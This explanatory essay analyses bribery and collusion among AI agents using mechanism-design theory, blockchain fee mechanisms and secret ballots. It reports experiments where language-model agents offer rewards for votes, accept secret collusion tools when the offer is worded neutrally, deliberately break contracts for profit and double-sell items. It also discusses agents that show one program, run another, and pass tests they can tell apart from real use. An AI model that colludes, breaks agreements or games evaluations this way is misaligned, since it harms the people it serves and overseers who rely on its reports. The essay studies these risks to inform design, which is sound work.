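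Agents built on the same model may be unusually good at judging each other's preferences. If two copies had the same instructions and information, each could consider what it would accept in the other's place. Even knowing only the model family could help, because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that attitudes to risk differ between families. The vote with an unknown value showed that a small clue can be enough to make bribery profitable. Sharing a model therefore brings agents closer to Schummer's assumption and to his impossibility result.

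But an agent's stake in a decision probably comes mostly from its owner's goals and its prompt, which can be private. Two copies of one model may want opposite outcomes if they work for rival companies. An agent may not even know its own preferences well enough to predict a copy's. Models in Bai and colleagues' tests forecast their own token use poorly, and a copy would have no better basis for a forecast.

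A briber can't solve this problem by asking, because an agent that hopes for a bribe has a reason to claim that it would otherwise vote the other way. Past votes are better evidence. In a DAO with a public voting record, a briber might learn which members care little about a given kind of proposal without seeing their prompts.

Keeping goals private thus protects best against deals between two agents in a single vote with no history. It offers little protection against conditional promises to a whole committee, or in an auction, even when bidders know nothing about each other, as in Eső and Schummer's model.

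### Promises that software can enforce

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it automatically when certain conditions are met. If a DAO records its votes on the same blockchain, agent 2 could deposit 0.3 in a contract that pays agent 1 if agent 1 votes for A and otherwise returns the money. This bribe works as long as the payer's promise is binding, and the contract makes it binding.

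A smart contract could also run the scheme for buying five votes. The briber would deposit 3.03, and the contract would count the votes, pay out 0.05 and return the other 2.98. The deposit would also show voters that the briber can pay. But a smart contract can act only on information that reaches the blockchain. It can enforce a payment in tokens for a public vote, but it can't easily verify whether one agent did useful work for another, or how an agent voted in a company's private system.

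Researchers already let language models write agreements of this general kind. *CoopEval* (2026) places the models in social dilemmas and asks each one to propose a contract, or a mediator that can act on the players' behalf. These are meant to sustain cooperation, but an agent that can draft a contract to share the gains from cooperating could probably also draft one to pay for a vote.

Agents may be able to do without a third party if they can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

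*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains how this changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's program defects too, so neither has a reason to switch.

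Requiring exact copies is strict, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two copies of this program meet, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Despite the apparent circularity, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both find the proof if the length limit is high enough.

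The bribe in the table above is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the same method can enforce it. Agent 1's program votes for A only if it can prove that agent 2's program will pay, and agent 2's program pays only if it can prove that agent 1's will vote for A. Neither agent gains by submitting a program that cheats. This requires programs that control the vote and the wallet, not just describe what their owners intend.

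Readable code makes such deals possible but doesn't guarantee them, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds spread. When every program could read the others in full, every sampled population ended in full cooperation. When programs had only partial information about each other, more information generally led to more cooperation.

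Language models can read code of this kind fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names. Newer models can probably do better.

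This is a large advance on earlier attempts. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in an early tournament of programs that could read each other, analysing code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. The paper instead uses strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. It argues that two strategies with similar conditions for cooperating will recognise each other and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters, because the original form of program equilibrium faces serious practical obstacles.

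But a language model agent is harder to read than a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast submitted code, which others can inspect and test, with the opaque weights of a neural network. An agent can also show one program and run another, or act on a private prompt that overrides the code it showed.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that this kind of deception can remove the whole benefit of readable code. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the original game. In the table, that means no payment and a vote for B. Testing an agent beforehand helps only if the agent can't tell the test from the real vote. Otherwise it can pass every test and still take the money and vote for B.

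The briber doesn't need to know agent 1's code or its owner's instructions if the vote is public and a smart contract pays only after agent 1 has cast the vote the briber wants. Private code and prompts therefore protect a rule mainly when the briber has to pay first or can't see the vote.

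## Do language-model agents offer, accept and honour bribes?

Language-model agents offer each other rewards for votes, at least when prompted to maximise their own earnings, but they break most of these deals. It is less clear whether payment changes their decisions. No published experiment seems to have compared a bribeproof rule with a bribable one, so we don't know how often agents would use the opportunities for bribery that must exist under Schummer's theorem.

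For a bribe to work, one agent has to find a false report worth paying for, another has to respond to the payment, and both have to keep the deal if nothing enforces it. Most experiments test only one of these abilities.

### Finding a false report worth buying

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether a model can find a beneficial lie on its own. The model votes in an election with four other voters and three to five candidates. It sees its true ranking of the candidates, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots. A program then checks every ballot the model could have cast to see whether a false one would have produced a winner higher in the model's true ranking. Such a ballot exists in half of the 600 elections.

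They report baselines for this test but no results for language models. A voter that picks a valid ballot at random gets a better winner in 22% of the elections where that is possible, so a model that succeeded a fifth of the time would be no better than chance. The random voter's rate ranges from 13% under the Borda count, which awards points for each position on a ballot, to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidates one by one.

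*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports results for rules that match participants with partners according to their reported rankings. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places first with those who ranked them first, agents that knew the others' preferences misreported their own and got better matches. Under two strategy-proof rules, they mostly told the truth. So the models responded to the rule's incentives to some extent, although some of their lies may have come from misunderstanding the rules or overthinking them.

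The strategy-proof rules in that study would not stop bribes. One of them, random serial dictatorship, lets agents choose in a random order. Suppose two agents both value item X more than item Y, agent 1 by 0.1 and agent 2 by 0.8. If both rank the items honestly, each gets X half the time. If agent 1 ranks Y first, agent 2 always gets X. Agent 1 then loses 0.05 on average and agent 2 gains 0.4, so a bribe between those amounts leaves both better off. The study had no side payments, so its agents could not make this deal.

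A briber also has more to work out than a voter acting alone, because it must consider other agents' lies and how much worse off each lie would leave them. With five voters and five candidates, each of the other four voters can submit 119 false rankings, for a total of 476 possible lies. If the briber knew everyone's preferences, a short program could check them all almost instantly. The difficulty of the search is therefore weak protection in a small vote if agents can write and run code.

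### Offering rewards for votes

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a game where they have something to sell and something to pay with. Five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% and is then divided equally. Every five rounds, the agents elect one of themselves as manager, who can punish or reward the others. Before the vote, candidates can send private messages to individual voters.

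Each token the manager spends on a reward lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so the exchange rate λ is 3. In one version, the manager also earns a salary of 5 tokens per round, or 25 between elections. A candidate could promise two voters rewards of 6 tokens each, pay 4 tokens in total and keep the other 21 from its salary. Those two votes and its own would give it a majority.

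Seyedin and colleagues tested groups in which every agent used the same model, with and without the salary. The table gives the number of private offers to exchange a vote for a reward per 100 agent-rounds, equal to one game with five agents and 20 rounds.

| Model | Offers without a salary | Offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
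| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary more than doubled Qwen's rate and led three other models to start making offers. When the job cost the manager 3 tokens per round, agents made fewer offers. The low rates rest on very little data. Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five games per setup, so Grok's rate of 1.4 amounts to about seven offers in total. A language model also helped classify the private messages, and nobody checked these classifications against human judgment.

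The prompt encouraged this behaviour by telling agents to maximise their own total earnings and mentioning that candidates could send "private deal messages". The experiment shows that some models will trade rewards for votes when the prompt suggests making deals, and that more of them do so when the office pays, but not that they would come up with the idea themselves. Newer models may be better at spotting a profitable deal or more reluctant to make one.

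It is also unclear whether these deals would count as bribes in Schummer's sense. Voters in the game have no reason to prefer one candidate over another except what each would do as manager, so a voter that supports the candidate promising it the most tokens may be voting honestly. In groups of a single model, the incumbent won all 27 elections, so the offers never helped a challenger win, although they may have helped incumbents keep the job.

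An agent can also offer a bribe by promising that its owner will do something in return. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a staffing task in which agents based on Qwen3.8 Flash represented employees, and reports 81 message threads in which an agent offered a coworker's agent a favour. Some offers were only figures of speech, such as "I'll owe you for this one". In others, the agent had reasoned about what it could offer to make the other employee give way. One agent described its offer as "a commitment on Carol's behalf – modest, within reason". A spending limit on Carol's wallet would not have stopped this offer, because the agent was promising her future help rather than money.

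### Does payment change the decision?

The closest test of a direct bribe is in *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026). Ten models played Sheriff of Nottingham, a board game in which merchants try to get contraband past a sheriff and can offer gold to avoid an inspection. The sheriffs inspected 53% of the bags that came with a bribe and 55% of the others, even though 85% of the bags with a bribe held contraband, compared with 29% of the rest.

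A careful sheriff would have treated the bribe as a warning and inspected those bags much more often. The sheriffs may have ignored the warning in exchange for the gold, or they may never have noticed it. Both explanations fit similar inspection rates, so the result is only weak evidence that the bribes worked. Most of the models were small or old, and the strongest were GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) found the opposite of what a briber would want. An agent acts as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimates an account balance, such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for customers who won't pay. Someone then tells the agent, without evidence, that its estimate is too high or too low.

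In some versions, the challenger adds a career incentive. The partner in charge of the audit says that promotions are coming up and the agent is the front runner. The client's chief financial officer says that the company will be hiring next year and has been impressed with the agent's work. Wang compared these remarks with irrelevant remarks of about the same length, such as news that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

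The experiment covered twelve model settings, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. The inducement did not make agents yield more in any setting. On average, it reduced their movement towards the challenger's view by 5.8% of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's expectation. It also made agents 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to someone senior, and 59 points more likely to describe the remark as a threat to independence or in similar terms.

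But the remark only hinted at a promotion or job. It didn't make either depend on a new estimate, and it transferred nothing to the agent. Both hints also praised the agent, which may have made it more confident. Agents also held more firmly to their estimates when Wang used a remark that approved of the working papers but offered nothing. Compared with that remark, the inducement significantly reduced yielding in only four of the twelve settings. The stronger finding is that the models recognised the hint as improper, especially when it came from the client. They rarely objected to the promotion hint, and Claude Opus 5.5 never named it as a threat.

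Asking was more effective than offering a career benefit. The partner's unsupported objection, with no inducement offered, changed the estimate in at least some trials in every setting. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimate moved an average of 24 percentage points further across the gap than after a neutral request to confirm it. An agent that defers to colleagues may change its report without being paid, and a payment might only make it suspicious.

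The wording of an offer can matter more than its content. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two competitive games a private communication channel or secret strategic hints. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The basic offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

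Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused, but both accepted the same tools at least sometimes when the offer left out the language about unfairness. The table gives acceptance rates for the private channel.

| Model | Described as secret and unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
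| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A briber can choose its words, so a model that refuses an offer labelled as a bribe may still accept one labelled as a "consulting fee".

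GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance. It chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always refused. An agent that could try again would presumably learn to ask someone else.

This experiment tests willingness to collude more than willingness to sell a report. The agents received an advantage in the game rather than a payment, and they gave up nothing by accepting it. In Schummer's model, an agent that sells its vote accepts a worse outcome in exchange for money. Zeng and Rudzicz don't test whether language models would make that trade.

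### Keeping the deal

In the election game, the agents fulfilled 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the reward. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Claude's deals were more likely to succeed than Qwen's.

Nothing in the game enforced these promises. Once a candidate had won, paying its supporters reduced its earnings, and its only selfish reason to pay was that it might need their help later. Assuming the voters kept their side of every deal that the manager broke, managers paid only about 35% of the time after receiving the promised vote.

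Unreliable promises would raise the price of a vote. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 by voting for A and will be paid only afterwards. If it expects payment 35% of the time, it needs a promise of more than 0.28. Even a briber that always pays would have to offer that much, nearly three times the voter's loss, unless it could prove that it pays. Agent 2 in the original three-agent vote could still afford this, because A is worth 0.8 to it. Unreliable promises therefore stop some bribes, but not those where the briber has much more at stake than the voter.

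Newer models also break agreements for profit. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers under contracts lasting several weeks. Their partners in this test were programs that kept the contract as long as the model did, but the models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

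GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest breach rate when acting as the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. A briber that pays after the vote also gets what it wants before it has to pay. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning suggested that 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate. However, these were ordinary supply contracts, and a model might be more or less willing to break an improper deal.

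The same models were much more reliable when told in the prompt not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the partner again. With such prompts, they broke the contract first in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games. An owner could therefore probably make its agent a more trustworthy briber by adding one sentence to the prompt.

A vote seller can also cheat by selling the same vote twice. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace run by language-model agents, all five tested models tried more often to promise one item to several buyers when the prompt gave them sales targets and deadlines, though it didn't ask them to break any rules. An agent under similar pressure might take money from both sides of a vote. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also finds that leading models break public promises when doing so benefits them.

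Some agents keep their agreements. In *SCARCE* (2026), two coding agents tied in their bids for first place in a queue. One let the other go first in return for a promise of support the next time they tied. They tied again in the following round, and the agent that had made the promise, based on GLM-5.3, kept it. This is a single example, and the agent lost little by keeping its promise because every agent still got all the time it had asked for.

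The secret alliances were also fairly stable. In Liar's Bar, one of the games Zeng and Rudzicz used, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. When small open models had a private channel, they agreed not to challenge each other in 74% of their messages, and their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%. An ally that kept this agreement could expect protection for its own bluffs in later turns, whereas a newly elected manager had already received the vote it wanted. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that collusion between agents can outlast the reward that started it.

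### Why do the results differ?

The experiments offered agents very different things and gave them different goals.

| Study | What the agent could gain | What it had to do | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyedin and colleagues | Tokens from the manager | Vote for a candidate | Maximise its own earnings |
| He and colleagues | Game gold | Let a bag pass | Pursue its role in the game |
| Wang | A possible promotion or job | Nothing specified | Give its best audit estimate |
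| Zeng and Rudzicz | A secret advantage | Join an alliance | Maximise survival and points |

Removing a selfish goal from the prompt greatly changes how some models behave, but it is not a reliable safeguard. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private channel, and all eight open-weight models behaved as before.

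An agent can also infer from its role which payments are improper. Under auditors' professional code, a job with a client is a threat to independence, and a model has probably seen many descriptions of such rules in training. A candidate in an invented election game has no such code, and the prompt presents private deals as a normal part of campaigning. An agent voting on a DAO's budget may be more like the candidate than the auditor.

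The institution that agents work in can also affect how corrupt they are. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, placed agents in three simulated governments and used a language model to look for abuses of authority and improper exchanges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agents, it found cases serious enough to count in 0%, 10% and 60% of runs, depending on the government. Rates were lowest where the agents shared authority and oversight. However, one small Qwen model reached 100% under all three governments, so structure didn't help with every model. The study covers corruption in general and doesn't test paid votes.

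The studies also differ in whether the payment is real to the agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) sets three conditions for an incentive. The agent must know the amount before it acts, payment must depend on a verified result, and the agent must be able to use what it receives. Wang's hint meets none of them. The rewards in the election game change an agent's score, but nothing guarantees the manager will pay. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses offers that depend on a chosen action, but they promise only "significant compensation", so an agent can't compare the payment with what it would lose.

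The tokens and gold in these games only count toward a score. An agent with real work to finish might care more about extra compute than about a higher score, or it might ignore both and follow its instructions. The experiments so far can't show which, because none paid for a vote with something the agent could use after the game.

### The missing comparison

A direct test of Schummer's theory would keep the agents and the payments the same and change only whether the rule is bribeproof. The median rule suits this test because a small change in the agents' preferences can make it bribeproof or not. With ideal budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the rule is bribeproof if each agent's loss equals the distance from its ideal, but not if the loss equals the square of that distance. The experimenter could run both versions, with all payoffs multiplied by 1,000 to make the difference easy to notice.

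If agents respond to these incentives, they should make deals only in the second version. If they make as many deals in the first, some are paying for lies that lose money. Bribeproofness would then give less protection than the theory suggests, because it removes only the profit from bribery and can't stop an agent that miscalculates from making a deal.

The experimenter could also find out why a deal fails by helping the agents with one step at a time. The experimenter could tell the briber which lie is profitable, so that it doesn't have to search for it, or have a program pay automatically after the vote, so that the deal doesn't depend on trust. If the middle agent in the second version still reports 0.5 when a guaranteed payment would more than cover its loss, it has either misunderstood the offer or refused it.

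Much of what such a test needs already exists. In *CoopEval*, agents can propose contracts that move payoffs between players, and choose one by approval voting, in which each agent can support several proposals. The study of matching rules compares how agents report under different rules. Nobody seems to have combined the two by letting agents pay each other for their reports and varying the rule.

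## What can a designer do when no useful rule is bribeproof?

A bribe usually works only if one agent's report affects another's payoff, the briber can check that it got what it paid for, and the deal leaves the pair better off. A designer can try to prevent any of these conditions, or can instead allow open payments and hope that bargaining among everyone leads to a better outcome than secret deals between a few.

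### Fix the price before anyone reports

Suppose a company sells access to a dataset to three AI agents that value it at 10, 9 and 3. It fixes a price of 6 before hearing from any of them. The first two buy and gain 4 and 3, and the company earns 12. Since the company can serve any number of buyers, one agent's purchase doesn't affect another's payoff, so no agent has a reason to bribe another. Every agent gets the result it likes best, as with the two air-conditioned offices.

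Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, study agents that each either get what they want or don't, and have one private value for getting it. They prove that if a rule resists collusion by every pair that can share money, an agent's chance of winning with a given report can't depend on what the others report. Such a rule also resists collusion by larger groups.

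Their proof is shorter than Schummer's. Suppose agent i raises its report from v to b, and its chance of winning rises from x(v) to x(b). The lie costs agent i at most (b − v)(x(b) − x(v)). If agent j gained more than that, it could profitably pay agent i to lie, so a bribeproof rule limits j's gain to this amount. If the lie is split into k equal steps, the same reasoning limits j's gain at each step. Each step is 1/k as long, and the rises in the chance of winning still add up to x(b) − x(v), so the limits add up to 1/k of the original. This total shrinks to zero as k grows, so agent j can't gain from the lie. The same argument in reverse shows that j can't lose either.

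In *Joint misrepresentation with bribes*, Bu (2016) reaches a similar result without requiring all preferences to be quasi-linear. Posted prices are the only non-trivial rules for assigning objects that don't impose results on buyers, leave no buyer envying another, and resist groups that make side payments and lie together.

The price must not depend on demand. Goldberg and Hartline give the example of a good that costs 100 to produce, with the cost split equally among as many agents as will pay their share. One agent values the good at 0.99, 98 agents value it at 1, and the last values it at 100. If all are honest, only the last agent buys, at a price of 100. If the first reports 1 instead, all hundred buy at a price of 1. The first agent loses 0.01 and the last gains 99, so the last can bribe the first to misreport and both come out ahead.

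A seller that must set its price in advance can lose a lot of revenue. The company selling the dataset could have earned 18 at a price of 9 if it had known the agents' values. Suppose it knows only that values lie between 1 and 100. Goldberg and Hartline consider buyers who all have the same value, which is at least v with probability 1/v. A price of 2 sells half the time and a price of 50 sells 2% of the time, so both earn 1 per buyer on average, as does every other price in the range. A seller that knew the value would charge that value and earn 5.6 per buyer on average. So no posted price can guarantee more than 18% of what the best single price would earn.

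### Why supply must not run short

Posted prices stop being bribeproof when more agents want the item than can have it. Suppose a seller has one item at a price of 6, two agents value it at 10 and 9, and a fair lottery decides who can buy it. Agent 1 expects to gain 2 and agent 2 expects to gain 1.5. Agent 1 can pay agent 2 a bribe of 1.7 to withdraw, which leaves both better off, with gains of 2.3 for agent 1 and 1.7 for agent 2.

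This bribe is fairly harmless, since the seller still gets 6 and the item goes to the agent that values it more. A designer who rules it out has to accept a large loss of value. Suppose a bribeproof rule for one item guaranteed at least half of the highest possible value. If one of three agents values the item at 1 and the other two value it at 0, that agent must get it at least half the time. An agent's chance of winning can't depend on the other agents' reports, so each agent must still win at least half the time when all three value the item at 1. The rule would then hand out at least 1.5 items on average, but there is only one. With more agents, Goldberg and Hartline's argument rules out every other fixed fraction too.

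If agents can trade the goods afterwards, the price must also be the same for everyone. Otherwise an agent that can buy at 4 will buy on behalf of another that would have to pay 8.

With many buyers, a seller can learn a good price from their reports and still usually resist manipulation by small groups. Goldberg and Hartline's auction counts how many agents would pay each candidate price. It rounds each count down to a point on a randomly placed scale, where each point is, say, twice the last, and chooses the price with the highest product of price and rounded count. Five liars can change a count by at most five, which matters only if the count is close to a rounding point. They have about a 1.4% chance of being able to change the rounded count if 1,000 agents would pay the price, but a 74% chance if only 20 would. The seller is guaranteed slightly less than half of what the best single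 price would earn, provided the candidate prices are close together.

### Ask agents who their partners are

In an ordinary auction, the seller can't tell whether a bid is low because the bidder's value is low or because a rival paid the bidder to bid low. In *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness*, Chen and Micali (2012) avoid Schummer's impossibility by asking each agent to report its coalition as well as its value. Agents may form any number of coalitions, share money and coordinate perfectly. Under Chen and Micali's mechanism for selling a single good in limited supply, every coalition does best when its members report both truthfully, whatever the others do.

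A simpler scheme than theirs shows why a coalition might admit that it exists. Suppose two copies of a licence are for sale and four bidders value a copy at 10, 9, 8 and 4. Under VCG with honest bids, the top two pay 8 each and gain 3 in total. If they collude in secret, their best plan is for the second to bid zero. The first then pays 4 and the pair gains 6, but the other copy goes to the bidder that values it at 8 instead of the one that values it at 9.

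Suppose the seller treats a declared coalition as a single bidder and charges it for the loss it causes the others. Without the pair, the others would have got 8 + 4 = 12, so the pair gets both copies for 12 and gains 7. The pair does better by declaring itself than by lying, and the copies go to the bidders that value them most. But the seller receives 12 instead of 16. Where collusion is illegal, the pair would also be admitting that it broke the law, so the designer would have to promise immunity.

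Chen and Micali's approach requires the designer to know the highest value anyone might have and to be able to impose high fines. Deckelbaum and Micali (2017), in *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, built a mechanism without these requirements for selling several copies of a good. They also proved that no such mechanism exists for auctions in which bidders may assign any values to packages of different goods.

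The earlier sale of two radio licences suggests why packages are harder. The two small bidders would not declare themselves under the simple scheme, because they would lose if they did but can win without paying if they overbid separately.

The simple scheme also fails in the three-agent vote, where option A is worth −0.1, 0.8 and −0.9 to agents 1, 2 and 3. Agents 1 and 3 owe 0.8 for the loss they cause agent 2 if they declare themselves, but nothing if they stay silent and agent 1 reports −0.9.

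### When the auctioneer can join the deal

So far, we have assumed that whoever runs the rule is honest. On a blockchain, users bid for limited space in each block, and the block producer, or miner, decides which transactions to include. The miner can leave out bids, add fake ones and make private deals with users. Smart contracts make those deals easy to enforce.

Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proposed a condition called side-contract-proofness for this setting. It requires that no coalition of the miner and up to c users can increase its total payoff by departing from the rules (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024, *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*).

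Ethereum's fee mechanism meets this condition while blocks have room for everyone. It charges a posted price and burns the money, so nobody receives it. Suppose the fee is 6 and a transaction is worth only 5 to a user. If the miner kept the fee, it could secretly refund 3, leaving the user with a gain of 2 and the miner with a gain of 3. Because the mechanism burns the fee, the miner has nothing to refund.

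Chung and Shi proved that when a block is full, no useful mechanism, even a randomised one, can both make honest bidding best for each user and resist a coalition of the miner and a single user. The "censor-then-replace" attack described in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) gives some intuition. Suppose a transaction worth 10 gets the last place in the block for 6, and one worth 8 misses out.

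1. The miner ignores the first user's bid of 10.
2. The second user bids 10 in its place and adds a fake bid of 8.
3. The mechanism receives the same bids as before, so the second user gets the place for 6.

The second user gains 2, which it can share with the miner, and the first user loses 4. To prevent this, a mechanism would have to include everyone whose value exceeds what a winner pays, but a full block may not have room for them all.

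Chung and colleagues found that about 2.3% of Ethereum's blocks were full between 1 January and 5 February 2024. They also tried a weaker condition from Tim Roughgarden, which requires that the miner and all the users together cannot take more from the protocol. When blocks can fill up, no mechanism that asks for true values can meet even this condition while making honesty best for each user and for the miner. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, confirm that Roughgarden's condition is strictly weaker than Chung and Shi's.

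A miner can also threaten users. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) considers a miner that censors anyone who doesn't privately pay it an extra 5 dollars. A posted price can remove the incentive to do this if it is already the price that earns the miner the most. Suppose users' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and the miner keeps a fee of 5. It earns 2.5 per user on average. If it demanded 1 more, only 40% of users would pay, and it would earn 2.4. If the mechanism burned the fee of 5 instead, demanding 1 more would raise the miner's revenue from 0 to 0.4 per user.

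Burning therefore protects against secret refunds but encourages threats, while letting the miner keep the fee does the opposite. Ganesh and colleagues report that no mechanism can resist both refunds and threats while making honesty the best strategy for users and miners. Without encrypted bids or randomness, only posted prices resist threats, and they need unlimited space and a good estimate of users' values. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) favours an auction with encrypted bids, in which winners pay the highest losing bid. This auction works when space is limited and resists threats, but it doesn't prevent collusion between parties that trust each other.

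Zhang and colleagues accept that some deals will be profitable and instead try to prevent those that harm honest outsiders. Under their condition, nobody can make an honest participant worse off without becoming worse off too. If one miner controls the block, a mechanism can have any three of these properties but not all four: honest bidding, honest mining, revenue for the miner, and this protection against coalitions of the miner and a user.

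A committee of at least three miners can achieve all four if fewer than half are corrupt. The mechanism posts a price and holds a lottery among those willing to pay it. The committee needs a list of bids that no miner can censor and a random number, drawn after the list closes, that nobody can influence.

Some deals are still profitable. Suppose the price is 6, three miners split 3 of it equally, and the only potential buyer is a user whose transaction is worth 5.5. The user would not bid 6 without a bribe, but one miner can offer one. The user loses 0.5 on the transaction and the miner gains 1, which leaves 0.5 for the two to share. The other miners also gain, and no honest user loses anything.

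These conditions cover different deals from Schummer's.

| Condition | Who may collude | What the mechanism must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Bribeproofness | Two participants, one of whom lies | Any gain for the pair |
| Side-contract-proofness | The miner and up to c users | Any gain for the coalition |
| Roughgarden's condition | The miner and all users | Any gain for the whole group |
| Zhang and colleagues' condition | A user, the miner, or both together | Harm to honest outsiders that costs the colluders nothing |

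Schummer assumes that the operator follows the rule. Side-contract-proofness drops that assumption but doesn't cover deals between users that leave out the miner. Posted prices work for blockchain users while the block has room, because each user cares only about their own place in it. Voters, however, all share one outcome, so no price can separate their interests.

### Ballots that leave no receipt

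A voter who can't prove how it voted is hard to bribe, because it can take the money and vote as it likes. Cryptographers call a voting system receipt-free if a voter can't get evidence that would convince a briber of how it voted.

A program can produce a receipt in more ways than a person can. It can give the briber its voting key, its logs or a copy of itself to rerun on the same inputs. Special hardware can also certify which code an agent is running. A secret ballot for AI agents would therefore need several protections:

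- The agent votes in an isolated environment that releases no logs or certificates.
- It can secretly replace an earlier vote, so that a vote it shows to a briber may not be the one that counts.
- Giving away a key doesn't give away the final vote.
- The agent has some private information or randomness, so that a copy in the briber's hands can't reveal what the original did.

The owner must not see the vote either, because an owner who can check it may be able to sell it. This secrecy conflicts with oversight. In *AgentCity*, human adjudicators can see the voting record, which helps them hold owners responsible for their agents. A secret voting system could prove that it counted the votes correctly, but it couldn't show an owner that the agent had followed instructions.

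Even a perfect secret ballot doesn't protect the three-agent vote. Agent 2 can promise agent 1 a payment of 0.3 if A wins, without asking how anyone voted. Agent 1 knows A can't win without its vote, so it votes for A and gains 0.2.

Secrecy helps more when there are many voters. Suppose agent 1's vote has only a 2% chance of deciding the result, and A would win about half the time anyway. On average, agent 2 then pays about 0.15 for its offer of 0.3 and gains only 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Secrecy also makes the earlier scheme for buying five votes more expensive.

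When something is auctioned or divided, agents can often infer each other's reports from the result. For example, a bidder that pays its rival to bid low can tell from the price whether the rival did so.

### What a penalty has to achieve

A penalty deters two risk-neutral agents if the chance of detection times their combined fine exceeds their combined gain. In the first voting example, the pair gained 0.7 from the bribe. If a monitor detects one bribe in ten, their combined fine has to be more than 7. If each agent has deposited only 1 and its owner can leave without paying more, the pair can lose at most 2, so the monitor would have to catch more than 35% of bribes.

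*AgentCity* combines deposits with reputation, sanctions on human owners and a permanent record of transactions. Sanctioning owners helps because they can usually pay a larger fine than the agent's deposit would cover. But the record can show a payment without showing what it was for. A monitor has to tell bribes from real sales between agents that may trade thousands of times a day, and it may never detect a bribe given as compute.

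High fines also make mistakes expensive. Suppose agents bribe each other in 2% of 1,000 votes, and a monitor catches 10% of those votes but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 2 corrupt votes and 10 honest ones. A fine of 7 would then fall mostly on honest agents, unless someone checked the evidence first. Evidence is a problem in human markets too. *Characterizing Pairwise Strategy-Proof Rules in Object Allocation Problems with Money* cites the economist Paul Klemperer's point that much collusive bidding is hard to challenge in court.

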